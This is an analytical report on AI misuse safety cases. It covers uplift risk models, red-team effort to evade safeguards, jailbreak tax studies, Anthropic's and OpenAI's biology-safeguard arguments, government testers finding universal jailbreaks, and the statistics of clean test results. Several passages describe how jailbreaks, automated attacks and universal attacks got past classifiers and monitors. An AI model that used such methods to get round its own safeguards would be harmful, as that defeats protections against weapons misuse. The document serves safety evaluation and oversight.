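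Experts supply *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the damage from each success. They also estimate *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers keep trying, and *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* without the assistant. They use tests of the unguarded assistant to estimate *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), the chance of success with its help, and *Q*, the number of requests a novice would make per month. The red team's work gives *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. For any of these situations,

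risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, accounting for how long each one persists. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected successes per year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected harm.

The success curve for the guarded assistant, *p*ₚₒₛₜ, comes from

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

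An attacker who has had *r* requests answered has got as far as someone who made the same requests to the unguarded assistant, but has spent *E*(*r*) longer doing it. More attackers therefore quit before their chance of success becomes large. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, and the developer compares it with the threshold. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains *p*ₚᵣₑ where it needs *p*ₙₒₙₑ, evidently a slip.)

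The example safety case treats the number of people who start an attempt as constant. The estimate could be too high if strong safeguards put some people off before they begin, or too low if people who would never have tried alone decide to try with a capable assistant.

### A worked example

Clymer and colleagues keep their sample inputs on an interactive website, but this example uses simpler, invented ones to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Ten novices a year begin an attempt, each success causes $10 billion of damage, and the threshold is $500 million a year. With the unguarded assistant, the chance of success after *t* months is *t*²/1,000, and without any assistant it is a tenth of that. A novice makes one request a day, and evading the safeguards adds a day per request, as in the red-teaming example. The safeguards therefore double the time an attempt takes, so a novice gets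 as far in four months as they would have in two with the unguarded assistant.

| Attackers | Keep trying for | Success with no assistant | Success with guarded assistant | Success with unguarded assistant |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 1 month | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 months | 0.16% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 12 months | 1.44% | 3.6% | 14.4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.0198** | **0.0495** | **0.198** |

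The guarded assistant adds 0.0495 − 0.0198 = 0.0297 successes per year, or about one every 34 years. At $10 billion each, that is $297 million a year, so the developer can release it. The unguarded assistant would have added about $1.8 billion a year.

Changing one input at a time gives quite different answers.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---:|
| None | $297 million |
| Twelve attackers quit after a month, instead of six | $306 million |
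| The most persistent attacker continues for 18 months, instead of 12 | $567 million |
| A new account takes no time to get | $575 million |
| Each success causes $20 billion of damage, instead of $10 billion | $594 million |
| A universal jailbreak removes all the evasion time | $1,782 million |

In the original example, one persistent attacker accounts for about 73% of the added harm. Giving that attacker six more months nearly doubles the total, while adding six people who soon lose interest hardly changes it. This pattern depends on the chance of success rising faster the more time an attacker spends, which seems plausible for a project with many steps that all have to work. If the chance rose at a constant rate, the risk would be spread more evenly across attackers.

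The row about new accounts shows what the ban evaluation contributes. If anyone could get a new account immediately, the same jailbreak results would put the assistant over the threshold.

The developer can measure evasion time, but it has no comparable test for the number of attempts per year or the damage each would do. Any error in those two figures directly affects the result. If the true number of attempts were ten times higher, the added harm would be almost $3 billion, even though the red-teaming results would be the same.

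The formula can also produce a negative uplift. If evasion made everything take four times as long in this example, novices using the assistant would do worse than novices without it. A real attacker would stop using the assistant, so the developer should never count the success curve for the guarded assistant as lower than the curve for no assistant.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If it also made each successful attempt more damaging, the developer would have to raise *D* to compensate.

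### Keeping the estimate current

Once an assistant is public, far more people look for ways past its safeguards. The imaginary developer therefore releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working afterwards. Testers can spend months on a search, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on a novice's budget. The developer uses their results to update *E*(*r*), and so the estimated risk.

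Once the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to reduce it by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they checked it against a worst case by simulating many deployments in which novices started attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly defeated all the safeguards. Novices who were partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the faster pace possible without safeguards. The risk rose quickly once the jailbreak appeared, but it took three months to cross the threshold because attempts take a long time.

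On those inputs, a one-month response is fast enough only if the developer notices the problem within about two months, because the three months start when the jailbreak appears and the one month starts when an evaluation detects the rising risk. The developer would probably notice a jailbreak posted on a popular forum in time, but might not notice one that a few people kept to themselves.

The delay also exists only because the attempts are slow. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. That gap matters more now than it did in May 2025, because a cyberattack may not take months with help from a model like GPT-6 Astra. The argument fits a long laboratory project much better than it fits such an attack.

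### Paid testers and shared jailbreaks

The safety case requires red-teamers to be "more competent on average" than individual novices, and to have comparable resources and good incentives. This is plausible for most novices, since a professional who earns a bonus for success and sees a score after each try should do better than a beginner with neither.

The worked example suggests that the average attacker matters less than the most persistent one. The developer needs to know how its best testers perform over their longest efforts, but few companies will pay someone to attack the same assistant for a year. A paid tester also has a reason to stop once the likely bonus no longer justifies the time, while someone committed to causing harm may carry on. The effort curve is therefore mostly extrapolated at high levels of effort. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing to occasional tests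 because extrapolation is difficult. Continuous testing reduces how far the forecast must extend beyond the data, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with a year of effort.

Shared jailbreaks create a different problem, because they spare novices the work of finding their own. The example safety case therefore lets the red team use shared jailbreaks too. If one appears online, the effort measured in testing falls, as it does for everyone else, and the estimated risk rises. The developer's bounty and its black-market purchases are meant to catch some jailbreaks before they spread. These measures work best for jailbreaks that circulate openly.

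The uplift model also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if attackers share a jailbreak. This doesn't by itself make the average wrong, because expected successes add up whether or not the attempts are independent. But the developer has to average over periods with and without a working jailbreak. In the worked example, suppose a universal jailbreak circulated for two months of each year and every attacker got its full benefit at once. The added harm would average (10 × $297 million + 2 × $1,782 million) ÷ 12, or about $545 million a year, which is over the threshold. This overstates the effect, because a jailbreak that circulates for two months helps with only part of a year-long attempt. Still, a developer that expects jailbreaks to circulate occasionally should include them in its estimate as well as check that it could respond to one.

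The claim that the safeguards will stay in place may have the weakest support in the case. The evidence is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Logs or regular checks would be better evidence, because Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for some contractor traffic without any outsider interfering.

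### Whether jailbroken models become less capable

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive worse help than the unguarded assistant would give. Researchers call this drop in quality the jailbreak tax. Anthropic had reported a large one for two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4. A developer that could rely on such a drop would be able to claim a lower risk.

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, shrinks as models improve. They tested 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert red-teamers at British and American government institutes, and published research. They applied each jailbreak to five Claude models and asked harmless multiple-choice questions from five test sets, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak,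 they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it was allowed the most time to reason. (These losses are relative, so a fall from 80% to 74% correct is a loss of 7.5%.) Both models are now well behind the best available, and if the trend has continued, newer models lose less.

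The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. In a separate check with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got between 92% and 100% of them past the deployed classifiers, depending on the model. Versions that were better at evading the classifiers did not degrade the answers more than less evasive versions did.

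Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 21.8% on the test set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least, although Zhu and colleagues consider five test sets too few to settle whether the loss depends on reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance substantially on long, multi-step work, which is also where a novice would need the most help.

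The study also covers only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the averages include many attacks that nobody could use. Multiple-choice questions can also hide a loss of capability, since a model can guess some answers correctly. But the result for Boundary Point Jailbreaking doesn't depend on the averages, and it is enough to support the study's recommendation that safety cases should not rely on a jailbreak making the model much less capable.

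The example safety case mostly follows that advice already. The developer grades the red team's answers against the unguarded assistant's, so any real loss of quality lowers the scores. The simulation then assumes that an assistant with broken safeguards performs like one with none. Applying a further general discount would be a mistake. In the worked example, a universal jailbreak raised the added harm to $1,782 million. Cutting the attackers' chance of success by 33.1%, Haiku's loss in test accuracy, would reduce that to $1,127 million, but using Opus's 7.7% would reduce it only to $1,630 million. Test accuracy is a crude stand-in for success at a real project, but a developer that borrowed the discount from an older model would clearly understate the risk.

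### Who chooses the numbers

Clymer and colleagues list "Expert assessment" as the evidence for the inputs to the uplift model, its six assumptions and the choice of test requests. The developer would probably choose the experts, and it may also set the threshold through its own safety framework, the document in which a company explains how it will manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A company that chooses both the experts and the threshold has a lot of freedom to reach the answer it wants.

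Outside estimates vary widely and often rest on judgement too. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* draws on a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters. In a scenario where AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite-level attacks, their median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives estimates of $7.9 billion, $39.3 billion and $78.7 billion for the harm from a safety-filtered release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. All three exceed the $1 billion legal benchmark used for comparison, but a developer with a $10 billion threshold would pass on the lowest figure and fail on the others. Automation could also let one person launch orders of magnitude more attacks, according to the same paper, in which case assuming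 a fixed number of attempts per year would be badly wrong.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure uplift by studying human users. Such studies could replace some of the guesswork, especially in the success curves. But researchers can't safely follow a weapons project to its end, and the studies wouldn't show how many people will attempt one.

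Some researchers doubt that multiplying such estimates together is worthwhile. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested that, for a related model of cyber risk, asking experts directly about total damage would be more informative. He added that profitable attacks could become more frequent, and that defenders who were losing money would improve their defences. Profit matters less for a lone novice planning a catastrophe, but the example safety case does hold both the number of attempts and the damage fixed.

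Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on its details. Pessimistic inputs would help, but they worry that using them too often would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead proposes recording how unsure each expert is and carrying that uncertainty through thousands of simulated outcomes. The developer could then report the probability that the expected harm exceeds the threshold. In the worked example, the number of attempts alone could be wrong by a factor of ten, so that probability would be much more useful to a decision-maker than the single figure of $297 million.

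## The arguments for releasing biology-capable models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published their reasons for releasing models that might help someone build a biological weapon. Both arguments relied on safeguards. Unlike the imaginary developer in the example safety case, neither company estimated the expected harm or named a level of risk it would accept.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its safety policy requires ASL-3 protections once a model can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and treated both as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

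Both companies presented their safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had crossed OpenAI's threshold. Even if the safeguards had failed in 2025, the models might have been too weak to help an attacker much.

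### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 requires safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The phrase is vague, so Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, begins by interpreting it. Anthropic takes this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals get and use these weapons and put significant obstacles in the way, but doesn't have to close every path or stop every attempt.

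Anthropic developed the threat model with biosecurity specialists from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and elsewhere. It describes a non-expert who works for weeks or months and needs dozens of answers. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use such a jailbreak, and the company mainly wanted to change that.

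Opus 4 had refusal training and Constitutional Classifiers, which at launch covered only biological weapons. Slower classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 for a reported universal jailbreak and hired firms to watch forums and black markets. It exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers.

The best evidence from human attackers came from a different system, whose classifiers guarded against chemical weapons. Anthropic estimates that the four people who got all eight questions answered in the public challenge of February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to beat.

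Anthropic reports mainly automated tests of the classifiers it was about to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks saved from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system tested in that bounty. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and 10,000 variations on 25 questions cover a much narrower range than 10,000 different questions.

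People also attacked the new classifiers and found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", all of which Anthropic says it could fix. The company doesn't state how many people took part or how long they worked, and a small number is much more reassuring after thousands of hours of skilled work than after fifty.

Anthropic also tested how well it could repair the classifiers. It took about 16,000 prompts from past red-teaming, split them by date, and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. This is good evidence that retraining works against similar attacks. However, the later attackers had never faced the retrained classifier, so the experiment can't show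 how soon they would have found a way around it.

### The argument as a claim tree

Anthropic wrote its argument as prose. Laid out as a tree, it looks roughly like this.

| Claim | Support offered | Rests mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim: the safeguards put significant obstacles in the likeliest paths to a weapon** | Claims 1 to 5 | Anthropic's reading of its own standard |
| 1. The likeliest attacker is a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months | Consultation with biosecurity specialists | Expert judgement |
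| 2. Effective universal jailbreaks will rarely be public | Claims 2.1 to 2.3 | All three kinds of support |
| 2.1. They are hard to find | Public challenge, bug bounties, automated tests | Measurement, partly on older systems |
| 2.2. Anthropic will notice any that appear | Bounty, monitoring of forums and of its own traffic | Promise of fast repair |
| 2.3. Anthropic can then fix them quickly | Retraining experiment | Measurement of the retraining; a promise for the rest |
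| 3. Jailbroken models give worse help | Scores from the public challenge; a trial with 24 people | Measurement |
| 4. Other routes are unlikely, such as private jailbreaks, abuse of exemptions, theft of the model or innocent-looking questions | Reasoning about each route; vetting and security controls | Expert judgement |
| 5. Anthropic will find out if any of this stops being true | Yearly reassessment; corrective action within 30 days of learning of an important change | Promise of fast repair |

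Claim 2 matters most because Anthropic considers a public jailbreak the most likely route to harm. It expects effective ones to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which could still mean 37 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak took ten days to fix, the slow end of Anthropic's range for quick fixes, the estimate would allow about four to seven public jailbreaks a year. If each took one day, it would allow ten times as many. The estimate therefore depends as much on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed as on how strong the classifiers are, and Anthropic published no calculation to support it.

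A day may also be long enough for an attacker to get meaningful help, since someone with a working jailbreak could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. The estimate is reassuring only if the questions arise gradually, for example because experiments keep failing and each failure raises a new one. Anthropic thinks this is more likely, but says it is unsure how much help someone could get in a short time.

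Anthropic treats any period when its output classifiers are down as similar to, but worse than, a period with a public jailbreak, and it expected such periods to be rare. The 11-month lapse it disclosed in 2026 affected contractors' traffic, so it doesn't refute that expectation for public traffic.

Claim 3 has weakened since 2025. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers scored on average about 69% as high as an unguarded model's. But contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, and on one of the eight questions their answers outscored the unguarded model's. Anthropic later found that the strongest attack it knew of reduced Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, so this branch of the argument is a poor one to rely on for newer models.

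### OpenAI's argument for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) uses a wider threat model, which covers both novices who want to make a known biological threat and experts who want help creating or modifying one. OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map the steps needed to acquire or alter a respiratory virus. It then marked as critical the steps where failure would badly delay or stop an attacker and where AI could help most. Like Anthropic, it concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months.

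The layers were an earlier version of those on GPT-6 Astra: refusal training, a topic filter backed by a slower monitor, and account bans. OpenAI made three claims about this system:

- Users cannot cause severe harm through the pathways in the threat model.
- If harmful help does get through, OpenAI will detect it and respond before severe harm results.
- Security controls further reduce the risk that someone steals a version of the model without safeguards.

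The first claim is much stronger than Anthropic's "significant obstacles", and also stronger than OpenAI's own conclusion. OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release, but considers the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks are hard to find, attempts may lead to bans, and it expects to patch any that become public. The evidence can support that argument better than the claim that harm is impossible.

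After refusal training, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts that biosafety specialists had written to defeat that training. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 92.1%, according to OpenAI's system card. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its test, which OpenAI had deliberately made hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed. OpenAI measured refusals and monitoring on different sets of prompts, so multiplying the two failure rates wouldn't show how much gets past both. For GPT-5, it reused the monitoring models and their old test results.

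Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates attacked ChatGPT agent and made 179 submissions, including some that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company either patched each of these or decided that its policy allowed the content. It didn't say how many it patched, so there could have been sixteen real failures or far fewer.

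The evidence for GPT-5 is easier to interpret because OpenAI reported more about the effort behind it. Nineteen biology specialists spent about 380 hours on the version for software developers and reported 46 potential jailbreaks, about one every eight hours. Only three contained information that OpenAI thought would give a weapon-maker practical help. In a separate campaign on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 good reports, a success rate just under 1%. OpenAI examined 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors.

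"Would have blocked" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because replaying old answers through a monitor is a static test.

OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process. The process identified every active tester, and staff banned them all. This shows that OpenAI can catch people who attack intensively for two days. Someone who patiently asks a few questions a week is harder to spot, and is more like the attacker described in the threat model.

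### What government testers found

Both companies gave early access to AISI and to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body that tests AI systems. These testers repeatedly found universal jailbreaks.

| System | Testers | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | AISI | 7 universal attacks that worked on early versions | Patched all 7 before release |
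| GPT-5 | AISI | Several jailbreaks that beat refusal training but not the monitor, and 1 that beat every layer | Was still patching that one when it published the system card |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Several universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after; no total published | Patched some, redesigned the safeguards after one, and was still using another to improve them in September 2025 |

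AISI's attacks on GPT-5's refusal training didn't make the model less capable, so without the monitor an attacker would have got its full help. One attack was more serious because it beat every layer of safeguards, including the monitor. OpenAI argues that anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. That is reasonable for the person who invents a jailbreak, but someone who receives a working copy can skip the trial and error. OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-5 before finishing the patch therefore depended on nobody else finding and sharing the attack in the meantime.

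The testers had large advantages. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI could use versions of the model with some protections removed, read the monitor's reasoning, and work with account bans switched off. From May to August 2025, it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked, which a better classifier wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI says AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags.

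OpenAI also gave CAISI early access for biological tests of ChatGPT agent, but the CAISI findings it described in detail concern computer security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits its findings to the two institutes jointly. One of their universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones working. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

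It's hard to tell from these results how secure the systems were. Neither company published how many hours the institutes worked, so outsiders can't compare seven attacks on one product with "several" on another. The testers' success shows that the developers' own testing had missed serious flaws, but the testers had so much help that an ordinary attacker might not have succeeded. OpenAI's seven patches also needed checking by someone else, and the company said at ChatGPT agent's release that it would give AISI the updated system for further tests.

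### Results with and without safeguards

A model with safeguards can do well on a safety test because the safeguards work or because the model could give little dangerous help even without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in 2025, argues that developers should therefore report results both without safeguards, to show how bad a failure would be, and with them, to show how likely one is.

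FAR.AI illustrated this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it tested their chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Both models answered 70–75% correctly, so they seemed about equally knowledgeable. When FAR.AI turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Based on the knowledge test alone, the two models would have seemed equally risky.

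In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which scored about the same. AI could therefore help with the task, but the jailbreak recovered little of that help.

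With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also gave the jailbreak group an extra day, which should have favoured it. Anthropic tested only one jailbreak and warns against assuming that others degrade the model as much.

OpenAI's novice study lacked the group with an unguarded model. Participants took one-hour quizzes about producing two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent.

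| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The safeguards may have been responsible, or an hour may have been too short for any AI model to make much difference. A group using the unguarded model would have helped show which explanation was right. OpenAI tested an unguarded version separately, and seven specialists rated its biological knowledge as close to an expert's, but their tasks were different from those in this study.

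OpenAI also cites the novice study as evidence that users can't assemble something dangerous from harmless-looking pieces over many sessions. The study can't support that conclusion because it was a one-hour quiz, and the threat model is a project lasting months.

### The case for obstacles and quick repairs

The best argument for the companies' approach is that safeguards used to be much easier to break. According to Anthropic, most attackers could once find a universal jailbreak with an internet search. By the time of these releases, unusually skilled people were spending days on one and risking their accounts while they worked. A developer that finds the jailbreak can fix it for everyone at once. If a weapons project needs months of help, an attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks, and many less determined people will give up.

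Bounties also give people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them to the company. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of work, Anthropic's top reward comes to $520 an hour. The company acknowledges that bounties won't work if black-market buyers pay more, and it planned to watch for such sales.

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed the approach. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends several of OpenAI's practices to other developers. It praises the company for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger, using outside red-teamers and continuing to monitor the model after release.

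### Who judges the evidence

Each company wrote and interpreted its own standard, chose most of the tests and judged the results. *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (Semafor, 2025) quoted the publication Transformer's complaint that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post by the creator of a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, argues that OpenAI's standard for protection against theft is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

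The companies' main argument for release is that they invited government institutes to test the models. The testing helped because the institutes found flaws and had no product to sell. But it was voluntary, and the institutes were looking for flaws to fix. Nobody had asked them to approve the release. In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

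Anthropic defends the lack of a numerical threshold by arguing that a precise target would be misleading, because nobody can estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics. It adds that stricter readings of its standard, such as requiring safeguards to be 100% effective, would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

This is a good reason not to claim a precise number of expected deaths, but a company could commit to more modest numbers. Anthropic could have promised to restrict Opus 4 if public jailbreaks were available on more than one day in five, a figure it had already forecast. Its policy requires it to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk is staying within an accepted range. The published report lists what the company will watch, but sets no such limit and describes the company's possible responses as examples "rather than commitments".

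Both companies also withheld a lot. Anthropic left out the details of its threat models and of how it would meet the standard on other companies' platforms. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. Both say fuller accounts could help attackers, and Anthropic adds that describing the threats it worries about most might encourage someone to attempt them. These are sound reasons to keep the details from the public, but an independent reviewer could still read the full argument and publish a verdict. Such a review would matter most for the threat model, because every later step depends on it.

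### The 2026 releases

By 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely on its models being too weak to do serious harm. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore needs better evidence for its safeguards than it did in 2025 to give the same assurance.

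Anthropic at first responded by launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says it accepted the frustration to legitimate users because misuse could be catastrophic. A filter this broad is easier to defend than a narrow one, because disguising a weapons question as ordinary biology no longer helps. The August update removed most of these blocks and gave up some of that advantage, although *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

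The company also relies more on vetting. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In the Opus 4 argument, Anthropic judged several routes unlikely, including abuse of a trusted customer's access. That route now leads to a more capable model, so the vetting needs to be tested as seriously as the classifiers.

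OpenAI's tests have become more demanding. In 2025 it mostly reported the share of individual prompts that the model handled safely, and for GPT-6 Astra it added the stricter scoring against adaptive attackers. AISI found seven attacks in 2025, while Astra's private red-teamers found none. But AISI had months of close collaboration and bans switched off, so the difference may be partly due to the testers.

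The standard of testing has therefore risen, at least at OpenAI. How its leaders use the results to decide whether the risk is acceptable has changed less. For both GPT-5 and Astra, they relied on an internal report and the advice of an internal group.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes part of the company's reasoning easier to check. It breaks the argument about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims and a stated likelihood. Critics can dispute one of these without first reconstructing the whole argument, which they have to do with the 2025 safeguards report. Anthropic also updated its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, so the company still sets the standard it measures its models against.

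Much of the disagreement is now about that higher threshold, called CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be below CB-2 but introduced protections against novel weapons anyway, and proposes intermediate warning levels to guide such decisions. The Mythos 5.1 review calls for new CB-2 tests, more trials with human participants and risk assessments by independent organisations.

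## How much a clean test result proves

A test that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would be likely to fail it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a formula that developers can apply before running a test. Kaur thinks developers claim too much from clean results, but that some critics are also wrong to treat safety tests as nearly worthless.

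### How a clean result changes the odds

Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving harmful answers to a share *p*ᵤ of test prompts, or acceptably safe, giving them to a share *p*ₛ. If the prompts are independent, a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of answering *n* of them without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of answering 520 without a failure, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance.

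Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the ratio of these two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

In this example the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who first thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 44%. The test result changes the estimate only slightly because an unsafe model would probably have passed too.

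A clean result is much stronger evidence of safety when failures are common. If unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.5%, then 458 clean prompts cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten, because an unsafe model would pass them all about 1% of the time and a safe one about 10%. But this also means that a developer testing a safe model would usually have a failure or two to explain.

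Kaur also finds that above a certain failure rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%. With 520 prompts, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. A result with one failure still divides them by about 7, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure instead raises the odds by about half. Whatever the rates, testers can prove that a model is able to give a harmful answer by reproducing it, but no number of clean prompts lets them rule that out.

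### When no feasible test is large enough

A tester needs roughly ln *k*/(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ) prompts without a failure to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of *k*. The table gives Kaur's figures for a safe model that fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
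|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How much a clean result needs to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, the developer should want the result to reduce those odds a hundredfold.

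Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one category of harm. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail less than about once in 72,000 prompts. It cannot reduce those odds a hundredfold if the failure rate is below about once in 11,000. Failures this rare can still matter for a service with enough users.

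Kaur doesn't say that the rate for any particular kind of weapons help falls below the line, since nobody has measured those rates well. The size of the prompt budget is also debatable. Anthropic's red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to one version of its classifiers, although the queries were far from independent. A bigger budget lowers the line only in proportion, so testing for failures a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many prompts.

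### Eight public test suites

Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against these figures. Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit measures how much a suite of that size could show if its prompts were good.
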